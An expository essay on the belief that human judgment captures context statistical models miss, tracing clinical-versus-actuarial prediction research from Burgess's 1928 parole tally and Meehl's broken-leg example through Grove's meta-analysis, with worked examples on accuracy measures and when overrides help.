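# The belief that human judgment captures context machines miss: its origins, its effect on deference, and its accuracy

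## What the belief claims and how it can be tested

Many people hold the human uniqueness belief, which is that a human judge picks up facts about a particular case that no statistical model can take in, and predicts better because of them. When researchers compare experts with statistical rules on the same predictions, the rules nearly always do as well or better. Even so, some people side with the expert, and they often give this belief as their reason.

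Suppose an admissions officer has to estimate how well an applicant will do in her first year at university. The office's formula, which uses school marks and test scores, predicts a grade point average (GPA) of 2.9 out of 4. In a twenty-minute conversation, the applicant told the officer that her marks dipped because she was working nights, and that she has since left the job. He thinks she will get 3.5.

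Estimating her grades is a *prediction task* because nobody knows the outcome yet, but the university will learn it in a year. The formula is a *model*, a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction, as a tally of points or a neural network also does. The night job is *context*, a fact about this applicant that bears on her grades but is not among the model's inputs. If the officer files 3.5, that is an *override*, while 2.9 would be *deference* and 3.1 would be partial deference.

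He might have other reasons to prefer his own number. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article, lists the wish for control and moral or emotional qualms separately from the belief that people have unique skills. That belief concerns only accuracy, so researchers can check it against outcomes.

### Three claims that can come apart

The officer's case for 3.5 rests on three claims:

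1. **Access.** He has relevant information that the model lacks.
2. **Use.** He turns that information into a better prediction.
3. **Recordability.** Nobody could encode the information, that is, record it as a number, a category or text that a model can use.

The first two are enough to justify following him today. The third bears on whether he will still have an advantage once the office redesigns its application form.

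The claim about access can be false even when the others are true. Suppose the officer notices how carefully the applicant thinks before she answers. He reads this correctly, he could never put it on a form, and meeting her improves his forecast. But careful students tend to get good marks, and her marks are already in the formula, so his impression, though new to him, adds nothing to the model's inputs.

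As an example of a failure of use, suppose the applicant's enthusiasm flags whenever she mentions the subject she has applied to study. This is relevant, but the formula doesn't include it, and it would be hard to write down. If it should lower the forecast by a tenth of a grade point and the officer lowers it by a whole point, his forecast will be less accurate than the formula's, even though he has more information.

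In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students at Carnegie Mellon University interview a fellow student for twenty minutes and then predict that student's GPA for one semester. The interviewers also had the student's earlier GPA and were told it was the best statistical predictor available. Their predictions correlated 0.31 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For students they had not interviewed, the same people managed 0.61, and the earlier GPA alone would have given 0.65. It is unclear whether the conversations contained anything relevant, but the interviewers made worse use of the earlier GPA after having them. The result rests on only seven semester grades. In a second study, participants watched recorded interviews, and their predictions were about as accurate with the interview (0.28) as without it (0.26).

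In the night job example, only the claim about recordability fails. The officer knows about the job, the model lacks it, and he may well adjust by the right amount, but a single question on the application form would have captured it. Even softer impressions can become inputs. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used a model of business school performance whose inputs included the quality of each applicant's interview and essay. A score like that surely loses some of what the interviewer noticed. The way to find out how much is to record the observation, add it to the model and see whether the person's advantage disappears. If it does, the office should change its form rather than let officers overrule the forecast.

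Access to context is harder to distinguish from the use of it. The usual test asks whether a person's judgment still helps to predict the outcome after the analyst accounts for the model's inputs. If it doesn't, the person may have had no extra information, or may have failed to use it well. A judgment that does help may reflect private information, or just a way of combining the same inputs that the model lacks. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to control what information the person and the model each receive.

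Dietvorst and colleagues controlled for private information by giving participants, who played admissions officers, the same data as the model. The participants still credited themselves with something like the uniqueness advantage. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (I am much better), they put themselves at 3.55 for detecting exceptions and 3.60 for treating each student individually. But the model's forecasts were more accurate, correlating 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

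When the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, the average rating for detecting exceptions fell to about 3, an even split. The two tasks differ in several ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people think humans are especially good at judging other people. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, lists finding "diamonds in the rough" among the things people think humans do better.

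### Two measures of accuracy

Which of two predictors "predicts better" can depend on which of the two most common measures is used. The *hit rate* is the share of predictions that are right or, for something like grades, within a set margin. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome, so large misses count for far more than small ones. A miss of 1.2 grade points adds sixteen times as much as a miss of 0.3.

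Here are five invented students:

| Student | Actual GPA | Model's forecast | Officer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

If a forecast counts as a hit when it lands within 0.25 of the actual grade, the officer hits three out of five (60%) and the model hits one (20%). But the officer's two misses are each off by 1.2, so his mean squared error is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 1.44 + 1.44) / 5 = 0.58, while the model's is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.094. The officer therefore has three times the model's hit rate but about six times its mean squared error.

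In a version of the example that favours the officer, Student E falls seriously ill and finishes with 1.1. The officer knew about the illness and forecast 1.2, while copying the model for everyone else. People who defend human judgment tend to have this kind of situation in mind. Psychologists call a fact like the illness a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a man whose broken leg upsets a safe forecast that he will go to the cinema. The model's mean squared error is now 0.512 and the officer's is 0.064, an eightfold difference from a single case. The hit rate only moves from one in five to two in five. Among 500 students, one such correction would raise it by 0.2 percentage points, which few studies could detect. A study that reports only hit rates can therefore miss the skill that the belief is about.

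For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant returns to court, the hit rate is the share of correct calls. When the forecast is a probability, the measure is squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score. In an example from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), someone gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it happens, so the score is (0.8 – 1)² + (0.2 – 0)² = 0.08. This version adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. Other researchers count only the first term, which gives 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

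Neither measure allows for some mistakes being more serious than others. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting the broken legs a formula misses, they would be more accurate overall. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument wrongly treats every error as equally important. An admissions office might care far more about missing one brilliant student than about misjudging ten ordinary ones, and an interviewer who catches the brilliant one could be worth having despite being less accurate on average. That is a fair defence of human judgment, provided the office decides how much each kind of error matters before it looks at the results, because deciding afterwards can make almost any record look good.

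### Why confidence does not settle it

The officer may feel sure of his 3.5. His confidence probably reflects how well the pieces of the interview fit together, and they can fit together without predicting anything.

Dana and colleagues tested this. In one version of their experiment, interviewers could ask only either-or questions, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began answering at random, using a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. The conversations continued much as normal. Afterwards the interviewers rated, on a four-point scale, whether they had got valuable information for predicting grades. The average was 3.31 after the half-random interviews and 3.00 after honest ones under the same either-or rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then described the set-up to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview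 they would want in order to predict accurately. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

In a real case that one author knew of, a job candidate arrived 25 minutes late to a panel interview and was offered the job on the spot. One panel member later praised her composure. She had been calm because someone had given her the wrong time and she thought she was early. Nobody on the panel asked a question that could have exposed the mistake.

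Professionals can have the same problem. In *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid (2016) asked people responsible for hiring to choose between two candidates at a time. According to Scientific American, the pairs came from the profiles of actual airline employees. All the participants saw test scores, and those who also saw information from an unstructured interview were more overconfident.

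Confidence sometimes goes with accuracy. In the study with recorded interviews, participants who felt more strongly that they had got valuable information predicted somewhat better. But those who felt they could infer a lot about the person predicted worse, and even among people who agreed that the information was valuable, predictions correlated only 0.29 with actual grades. People have no good way to tell by introspection which of these feelings to trust.

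Experience often fails to correct the feeling, because the officer never sees the grades of the applicants he turns away. Logg and colleagues make the same point about choosing employees and dating partners. Occasionally, though, an outside event shows how rejected applicants would have done. In 1979 the state legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season, from among applicants it had rejected largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, there were no meaningful differences in dropout, academic and clinical performance, or honours between these students and the school's original choices.

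### Where the phrase comes from

*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) calls the belief the "human uniqueness heuristic" and defines it as "the belief that human intuition incorporates unquantifiable contextual factors absent in machines". The definition comes from the paper's literature review. Its experiment doesn't test the belief, but measures how much weight an agent built on ChatGPT-4 gives to human predictions compared with machine ones. The definition contains all three claims. "Absent in machines" is the access claim, "incorporates" is roughly the use claim, and "unquantifiable" is the recordability claim. "Heuristic" is an odd word for the belief, since a heuristic is a mental shortcut and this is a statement that can be true or false.

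Feng and colleagues credit the idea to the 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues, but the phrase does not appear in that paper, and none of its experiments measured the belief. In most of them, participants received the same numerical advice labeled as coming from either a person or an algorithm, and they moved further toward it when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. If anything, this counts against a blanket faith in human judgment. It reveals little about the belief itself, though, because the human advisers were mostly other participants estimating things like a stranger's weight or a song's chart position. Unlike an officer who has met the applicant, they had no special knowledge of the case. Logg and colleagues allow that people may prefer advice from human experts.

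The 2019 paper proposes future research on "theory of machine", meaning people's everyday ideas about how algorithmic and human judgment differ in input, process and output. In an interview for McDonough School of Business' *Office Hours*, Logg explains input as the information used and process as how the same information is used. Input and process correspond closely to access and use, but recordability has no counterpart. The paper raises these differences as questions and does not report that people think humans take in context that machines cannot.

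*Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) later tested one part of the proposal. Participants predicted how a human judge and a computer judge would decide a case, given either a witness's account of the incident or general statistics. In the last two experiments, they expected the human to favour the witness's account and the computer to treat both kinds of evidence similarly. The first four experiments found no such difference, apparently because they illustrated the case with cartoons.

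The idea is much older than the phrase. Dietvorst and colleagues list objections to algorithms that earlier scholars had recorded, including that algorithms cannot properly consider an individual and cannot take in qualitative data. For both objections they cite a 1996 article by William Grove and Meehl, who had been arguing with clinicians about the broken-leg example since 1954.

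## 1928–1957: The unique individual and the broken leg

In the 1920s, American parole boards decided whom to release early by reading a prisoner's file, hearing him speak and forming a view of him. Minnesota's board had a list of things to consider, including the man's character, his habits and his crime. But Vold (1931) pointed out in *Prediction Methods and Parole* that the members had no guidance on how much weight to give each one. A few researchers began to ask whether simply counting such factors would work as well as the board's judgment, and the objections they met were early versions of the human uniqueness belief.

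### Burgess's parole tally

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a scoring method for the Illinois parole board. He took 21 facts about each man from the official files, including his offence, criminal record and work history, and worked out how often men in each category had violated parole. At Joliet prison the overall violation rate was 28.4%, but it was 44.4% for men with no work record, 30.3% for those who had done casual work, 24.3% for irregular work and 12.2% for regular work. A man got one point for every fact that put him in a category with a below-average rate, so irregular work earned the same point as regular work. Of the 68 Joliet men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points.

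Accounts differ on the size of the study. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives 1,000 parolees. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, corrected this to 3,000 (1,000 from each of three prisons), the same figure Vold gave in 1931. The best-known table covers only the Joliet men.

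Prison psychiatrists had also judged which men were likely to succeed, likely to fail or doubtful. Meehl's book, in the passages reproduced by Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports hit rates for two psychiatrists and for the tally. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but different ones for the tally:

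| Predictor | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, as Meehl reports it | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, as Recht reports it | 86% | 51% |

Meehl's and Recht's figures for the tally can both be reproduced from the Joliet table, Meehl's by predicting failure for every man with fewer than seven points and Recht's by using a cutoff of ten. The usual summary, that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, therefore depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of ten, the tally was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist at predicting both success and failure. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could set aside an unknown number of hard cases as doubtful.

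The tally had its own advantage, though. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion determined which facts counted as favourable, but according to Vold, Burgess used the violation rates of the men he was scoring, so the tally was in effect fitted to the outcomes it was tested on. With so many cases this probably didn't inflate its accuracy by much, but the accuracy was modest to begin with. Predicting that every Joliet parolee would succeed would have been right about 72% of the time, and the tally with the line at seven was right about 76% of the time. Schuessler (1955) reports in *Parole Prediction* that 22 published tables of this kind cut prediction errors by an average of only 16%.

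That left plenty of room for somebody with better information. Ferris Laune thought that knowing a man well should add to what was in his record, so in 1934 he asked several Illinois inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners they knew. By 1950 researchers could check what had happened to 110 of them. The hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The inmates presumably knew much that the files left out, but they often disagreed with one another, with correlations between raters of 0.34 to 0.62.

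Burgess did not want the tally to replace the parole board. Illinois began using his tables in 1933, and in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936) he warned against applying them too mechanically. If a man belonged to a group in which 1.5% violated parole, the board still had to judge whether he would be among the 1.5%. To help it decide, the board had a psychiatrist's report, details of his job and home arrangements, and a hearing with him.

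Burgess had some evidence that the board's judgment added information the tables lacked. At one institution, violations ran 40% below what the tables predicted. Part of the gap arose because the board had released more men from the low-risk groups, but after he corrected for this, violations were still 18.8% below expectation. The members might have been using private information to pick the better men within each group. However, Burgess also credited closer supervision, and violation rates may have been falling anyway. Schuessler describes a later check on 1,108 Illinois parolees from 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were lower than predicted throughout the table.

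### Sarbin's counselors

Theodore Sarbin's study, published in 1943, gave the human judges a much clearer advantage. He followed 162 students who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in autumn 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation that Sarbin had derived from an earlier group. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same students' first-term grades.

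The counselors saw both of those numbers, along with notes from a preliminary interview, extra aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest inventory and a personality questionnaire. They also had an eight-page form on which the student described things like hobbies, magazines in the home and whether there was a quiet place to study. The counselor then interviewed the student before classes began.

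For the 89 women, the counselors' predictions correlated 0.69 with actual grades, and the equation's correlated 0.70. For the 73 men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the two methods, but Grove and Meehl describe the gap for men as significant. The earlier reading seems safer, because a gap that large could easily be due to chance with only 73 students. Even a tie is a poor result for the counselors, though, because they had all the information the equation used.

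As with the Carnegie Mellon interviews, the counselors may have lacked useful extra information or used what they had badly. Another study in Meehl's book, by Melton, suggests that poor use was at least part of the problem. Fourteen counselors interviewed 543 new students for 45 minutes to an hour and, on the whole, predicted grades that were too high. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. Even when counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the equation's, although this result was only borderline significant.

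In 1936 Henry Chauncey had three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office predict the grades of 100 students from school rank, examination scores, letters and personal statements. One of the three did slightly better than an equation that used only rank and scores, but the difference could have been due to chance. By 1954 Meehl had counted 16 to 20 such comparisons, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better.

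### Allport's objection and Hill's reply

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to using such tables at all. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. In Allport's view, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, Allport concluded that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial."

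Even if he was right about causation, a parole board doesn't know all the causes. A tossed coin lying under a cup is already heads or tails, but someone who hasn't looked should still treat the chances as even. Grove and Meehl make the point with a prisoner whose captor forces him to play Russian roulette once. He can choose a revolver with one live round in its six chambers or a revolver with five. He would be foolish not to care which one he picks, even though a single game has no average.

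The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a medical version of the objection in 1952. Doctors had told him that every patient is unique, so a statistician has nothing to count. Hill replied that if this were true, doctors couldn't learn from experience either. A doctor prefers one treatment to another because of what happened to earlier patients, perhaps two or three, perhaps twenty. A doctor who relies on those memories is already generalising from a small group that nobody has counted carefully.

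I think of Hill's reply as decisive only against the strongest form of the objection.

This argument refutes the claim that group frequencies have no bearing on an individual. But a doctor could fully accept it and still say that the table leaves out a fact about this patient that changes the forecast.

The dispute rested on a distinction that the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband had made in the nineteenth century and Allport had pressed on psychologists in 1937. *Nomothetic* inquiry looks for general laws, as a theory of memory does, while *idiographic* inquiry tries to understand a particular person or event, as a biography does. Allport's followers thought that prediction about one person was idiographic work and that statistics were the wrong tool for it.

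Grove and Meehl accept the distinction as a difference in scholars' interests, but deny that anyone can do idiographic work without generalisations. A biographer who explains why a politician resigned relies on rough rules about people, such as that they tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Every fatal heart attack is also unique, yet doctors explain it with general facts about hearts. Whether studying the whole person improves forecasts is an empirical question, and Sarbin's counselors had tried to forecast that way.

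### Choosing a reference class

Allport's objection raises a real difficulty, because one person belongs to many groups with different frequencies. The group whose frequency is used for the forecast is called the *reference class*. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, where each class gives a different figure that is correct for that class. They start with the death rate for white men aged 75. His damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk and having quit smoking lower it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again.

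The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give a stable frequency. This is sensible, but frequencies become more stable gradually as cases accumulate, so the rule gives no clear stopping point. The number of cases also falls very quickly as a class narrows. In *Notes on the Case-Study and the Unique Case*, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer imagined describing a man called Smith by three traits, each with four possible values, at two points in his life. That gives 4,096 possible patterns, and ten traits would give about 1.1 trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

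A few facts are enough to make someone unique, so a statistician has to discard detail to get groups of a useful size. Burgess's 21 facts allow about 2.1 million combinations if each is treated as yes-or-no, and he had 3,000 men. He therefore treated all men with the same number of points alike, regardless of which facts the points came from.

Stouffer thought that an investigator studying the case had an advantage, because he can ignore traits that don't matter for Smith, ask about others that are not on any list, and trace them through Smith's life. But the forecast still depends on a general rule. If Smith failed twice and then succeeded twice, the investigator may expect him to succeed again, on the assumption that people who have been improving usually continue to. That assumption has exceptions, and a statistician could count them. A formula could also include Smith's record of successes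 and failures, as parole tables already did with previous offences.

Meehl's 1954 book defended at length the use of group statistics to make predictions about individuals. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, nobody had significantly improved on that defence in the following half-century. But Meehl also took seriously the possibility that a clinician could know a fact that ought to overturn the statistical prediction.

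### The broken leg

In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. The professor has broken his leg, but the formula doesn't account for this because such injuries are so rare that the researchers who built it had no reason to include them.

Grove and Meehl point out that although each fact of this kind is rare, there may be a great many of them, and together they could affect a sizeable share of cases. A person can recognise such a fact on meeting it, even though no formula could list them all in advance.

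Meehl returned to the example in 1957, in a short paper called *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He rejected both "always" and "never" as answers. His own was that people should override a formula very seldom, and only when the situation is about as clear as a broken leg. A broken leg differs from an ordinary clinical hunch in four ways:

1. It is an objective fact, which anyone can check with an X-ray or by looking at the cast.
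2. Its connection with staying at home is close to perfect, and rests on an enormous amount of shared experience.
3. It has much the same effect on everyone. A hip cast immobilises a shy professor and a sociable one alike.
4. The prediction needs no disputed theory. Psychologists of every school agree about what happens to people with broken legs.

A therapist might decide that a patient's joking manner conceals hostility and predict that he will therefore drop out of treatment. The prediction could be right, but the broken leg example does not support it. A colleague might see no hostility, and the step from joking to hostility may rest on a theory that half the profession rejects. Even if the patient is hostile, plenty of hostile patients stay, and whether he does may depend on his marriage, his job and how he feels about the therapist.

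The example also supports the human uniqueness belief less than it seems to. Like the applicant's night job, a broken leg would be easy to record on a form, and the formula lacks it only because it is so rare. The therapist's impression is much closer to what people mean by context a machine can't take in, but it has none of the four features that make the broken leg convincing.

### Patient Jones

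Meehl held that evidence can make a conclusion probable even when nobody has a frequency for it, so the lack of a table for a rare fact doesn't rule out overriding the formula. Nobody has counted how often professors in hip casts go to the cinema, but it is still reasonable to be nearly certain that this one won't, because we know about bones and plaster. A clinician may likewise reason from a theory about a patient to a probability without a table, though it is hard to know how much that probability is worth.

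Meehl's case of a patient called Jones shows how much it has to be worth. The formula gives Jones a 0.75 probability of success in treatment, or odds of 3 to 1. The clinician then notices something that the formula doesn't include and wants to predict failure instead. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are:

odds of success = 3 × (share of successful patients with the cue ÷ share of failing patients with the cue)

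Failure becomes the better prediction only when these odds fall below 1, so the cue must be more than three times as common among patients who fail as among those who succeed.

In an invented example, 400 patients have the same score as Jones, and 300 succeed while 100 fail. If the cue appears in 20% of the failures and 5% of the successes, 20 failing patients and 15 successful ones have it. Of those 35 patients, 57% fail, so the clinician should override the prediction of success. If the cue instead appears in 10% of the successes, 20 failing patients and 30 successful ones have it. The cue then lowers Jones's chance of success from 75% to 60%. The clinician should tell colleagues this, but anyone who has to make a yes-or-no prediction should still predict success.

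The higher the probability the formula gives, the stronger a cue must be to reverse the prediction. At a probability of 0.9, the odds that the professor will go to the cinema are 9 to 1, so the cue must be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets that standard, but few observations about someone's personality would.

To know whether a cue passes the test, the clinician needs both shares in the ratio, and both should come from patients whose formula scores are like Jones's. A clinician is likely to remember the patients who had the cue and failed, but may never have noticed how many had it and did well. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons on this habit: people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

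Even careful records may not help much when the pattern is rare. Meehl considered one that had appeared in only three past cases. Suppose those three patients had the same score as Jones and two of them failed. If the pattern means nothing, each had a 25% chance of failing, so the probability of two or more failures was about 16%. Three failures would be stronger evidence, with a probability of 1 in 64. But a clinician who has noticed a hundred meaningless patterns, each in three patients like these, should expect that for one or two of the patterns, all three patients failed by chance.

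### Checking the most confident overrides

Meehl proposed to get around this by testing the clinician's judgment instead of each separate cue. Clinicians would record their predictions and how confident they were, and researchers would later look at the cases in which a confident clinician had disagreed with the formula. Each override might rest on a cue that never came up again, such as a dream or a remark about a brother, but over several years a clinic could collect a hundred confident overrides. For yes-or-no predictions, the overrides would improve on the formula if more than half were correct.

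Stouffer had proposed much the same test. If an investigator felt about as confident in 50 earlier cases as in Smith's, and was right in 40 of them, the best estimate of the chance of being right about Smith is 80%. The test uses the clinician's confidence but checks it against past results. It is also fair to Allport's side, because the clinician can reach the prediction by any method, including one that nobody could write down. Meehl wrote in 1954 that once a clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially."

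If the clinic acted on the overrides during such a study, refusing to treat every patient whom a clinician expected to fail, it would never learn which of them would have succeeded. It could avoid this by recording the clinician's disagreement and treating the patient anyway, at least where that was safe.

Recht objects that scoring forecasts by their average accuracy biases the comparison in favour of statistics. He considers a group of people who have identical recorded facts and must therefore all receive the same forecast, *p*. If a share *q* of them succeed, the average squared error is *q*(1 – *p*)² + (1 – *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast by this measure is therefore the group's success rate, which is what a statistical table is designed to estimate.

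The mathematics is right, but it applies only when the person and the formula have the same information. Someone who knows which professor has the broken leg can make a different forecast for him than for colleagues with identical records, and can score better than the table on the same measure of accuracy. Recht's stronger point is that a doctor or a judge may weigh benefits to the individual that no accuracy score includes. That could be a good reason to give them discretion, but it would not show that they predict better.

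Meehl's proposal would have taken little effort, and it could have settled whether clinicians' most confident overrides were worth following. Almost forty years later, Grove and Meehl argued from the overall comparisons that overrides must usually do harm. They allowed that a few valid ones might be hidden among many disagreements that came from inconsistency or poor weighting, but they knew of no study that had looked for them.

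## 1958–2013: Comparisons in which people knew more than the formula

After Meehl's book appeared, psychologists ran more than a hundred comparisons between experts and formulas, and many of them hoped the experts would win. Grove and Meehl mention that Meehl also hoped the clinicians would win when he tried to follow his own advice about using one's head in 1959. In most of the comparisons, the experts had every fact that went into the formula and some others besides. The results therefore test the human uniqueness belief, but only roughly, because a person can have useful context and still lose by handling everything else badly.

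### Grove's 136 studies

In the 1990s Grove pooled these comparisons in a meta-analysis, which he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. He included studies of health or human behaviour, published in English since the 1920s, in which people and a formula had made predictions about the same cases. He generally left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists could. He also required both sides to have the same information, or one side to have everything the other had plus something more. The clinicians had more information than the formula in a majority of the studies, and the formula never had more than the clinicians.

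Grove found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. He converted the results to a common scale and represented each study by its median difference between formula and clinician. If the difference reached 0.1 on that scale, he counted the study as a win for one side. A difference of 0.1 is the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and the remaining 64 were roughly ties. (Recht, citing the full report, gives 46% for the formulas and 48% for the ties, so one study had probably moved from the first group to the second.)

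Grove had hoped to find the areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They came from different fields and involved different kinds of clinician. Years of experience and professional training made little or no difference either. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight to a mix of chance and the clinicians' extra data. This partly supports the other side, because context sometimes helps if the extra data explains even a few of the exceptions.

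In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners. Of the 48 comparisons that Recht cites from it, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. The clinicians did slightly better than in Grove's collection, but the pattern is the same.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the formulas' lead in the earlier meta-analysis as small but consistent, with an average effect of 0.12. If that figure is on Grove's scale, it corresponds to a hit rate of about 62% for the formulas and 50% for people.

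Grove and Meehl thought that ties should count for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also give an example in which the clinician was cheaper. A commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test by computer, while a clinician earning $30 an hour typically needed 10 to 40 minutes.

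The ties are a bigger problem for the belief in human uniqueness than the cost argument implies. As with Sarbin's counselors, a tie is a poor result for someone who has all of the formula's inputs and additional information.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Grove and Meehl used these results to argue that clinicians' overrides must usually be wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. A person accepts 900 of them and overrides the other 100. The two have identical records on the 900, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the 100.

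If the person is right in 40 of those 100 cases, the model would have been right in the other 60, so the person's total is 750 − 60 + 40 = 730. To beat the model, the person must be right in more than half of the overrides. Grove and Meehl reasoned that if clinicians as a group don't beat formulas overall, their overrides can't be right more than half the time.

The person in this example may still know something. Overriding the model in 100 random cases would be right only about 25 times, because the model is right 75% of the time. Someone who is right 40 times has real information about where the model is unusually weak. The mistake is to treat a reason for doubt as a reason to reverse the prediction, as the clinician does with the weaker of the two cues in Meehl's case of Jones. The earlier claim about access is therefore true here, but the claim about use is false.

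The argument is also less conclusive than Grove and Meehl suggest, because of how Grove defined a tie. If the person overrides the same 100 cases and is right in 90 of them, the total rises to 830, against the model's 750. On Grove's scale that difference is just under 0.1, so he would have counted the study as a tie. Rare but skilful overrides could therefore have gone unnoticed in some of the 64 tied studies. The argument is much stronger for the 64 studies that the formulas won.

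### Good overrides among bad ones

Grove and Meehl themselves raised a more serious difficulty, which is that a few good overrides may be hidden among many bad ones. A clinician who disagrees with a formula may not have noticed anything special, and may only have weighted the same facts poorly or inconsistently.

The 100 overrides in the illustration might divide like this:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Person right | Model right |
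|---|---|---|---|
| A special fact, as with the broken leg | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Poor or inconsistent weighting | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The person still gets 730 predictions right. If a manager forbids overrides based on special facts and changes nothing else, the person gets 4 of those 20 cases right instead of 16, and the total drops to 718. The better policy is to keep those 20 overrides and follow the model everywhere else, which gives 762 correct predictions (750 − 4 + 16).

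So the same overall record could support opposite rules about overriding the formula, depending on what causes the disagreements. Grove and Meehl suspected that most came from weighting, and they wanted clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding. But they had no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement, so they could only guess at the proportions.

There was at least good evidence that people often weight information inconsistently and that this makes their judgments less accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published an analysis of 29 clinicians who had judged from patients' scores on a personality questionnaire whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he checked the equations and the clinicians against the diagnoses, all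 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

The equation probably did better because it applied the clinician's usual weights every time, while the clinician applied them inconsistently. The gain was small, but by 1981 researchers had repeated the result in 15 studies. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that weights chosen at random did about as well as weights modelled on a clinician, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from consistency alone.

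Goldberg's result is weaker evidence against intuition than it is sometimes taken to be, because the clinicians saw only the test scores. An equation of this kind removes everything in a clinician's judgment that the scores don't explain, which is where a feel for the individual patient would show up. Since accuracy rose, that part of the judgment on balance made the judgments worse. But these clinicians had never met the patients and had no context to contribute, so their departures from their own habits were almost certainly either error or a subtler reading of the same scores.

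An older study shows that accuracy can depend heavily on how people combine facts. In 1941 the psychologist M. P. Wittman compared a prognosis scale with the predictions of psychiatric staff for 343 patients who were about to have electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. The scale added up 30 ratings from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some were plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, but others were impressions of the kind psychiatrists formed every day, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of patients, and the staff did so for about 45%. Even the staff's score was probably inflated, because Grove and Meehl suspect that knowledge of the staff's predictions influenced later judgments of how patients had done.

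Practice does not seem to solve the problem. In an earlier study, Goldberg told his judges after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, but they were still far less accurate than an equation that gave four scores equal weight.

### Why detail raises confidence

Clinicians in these studies had more information than the formula, and they would naturally have felt that the extra information helped. Stuart Oskamp tested that feeling in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave the case history of a young man called Joseph Kidd to eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, most of them graduates. They read it in four stages. The first gave a few lines about Kidd's age, work and military service, and the others covered his childhood, his student years, and his time in the army and afterwards.

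After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average.

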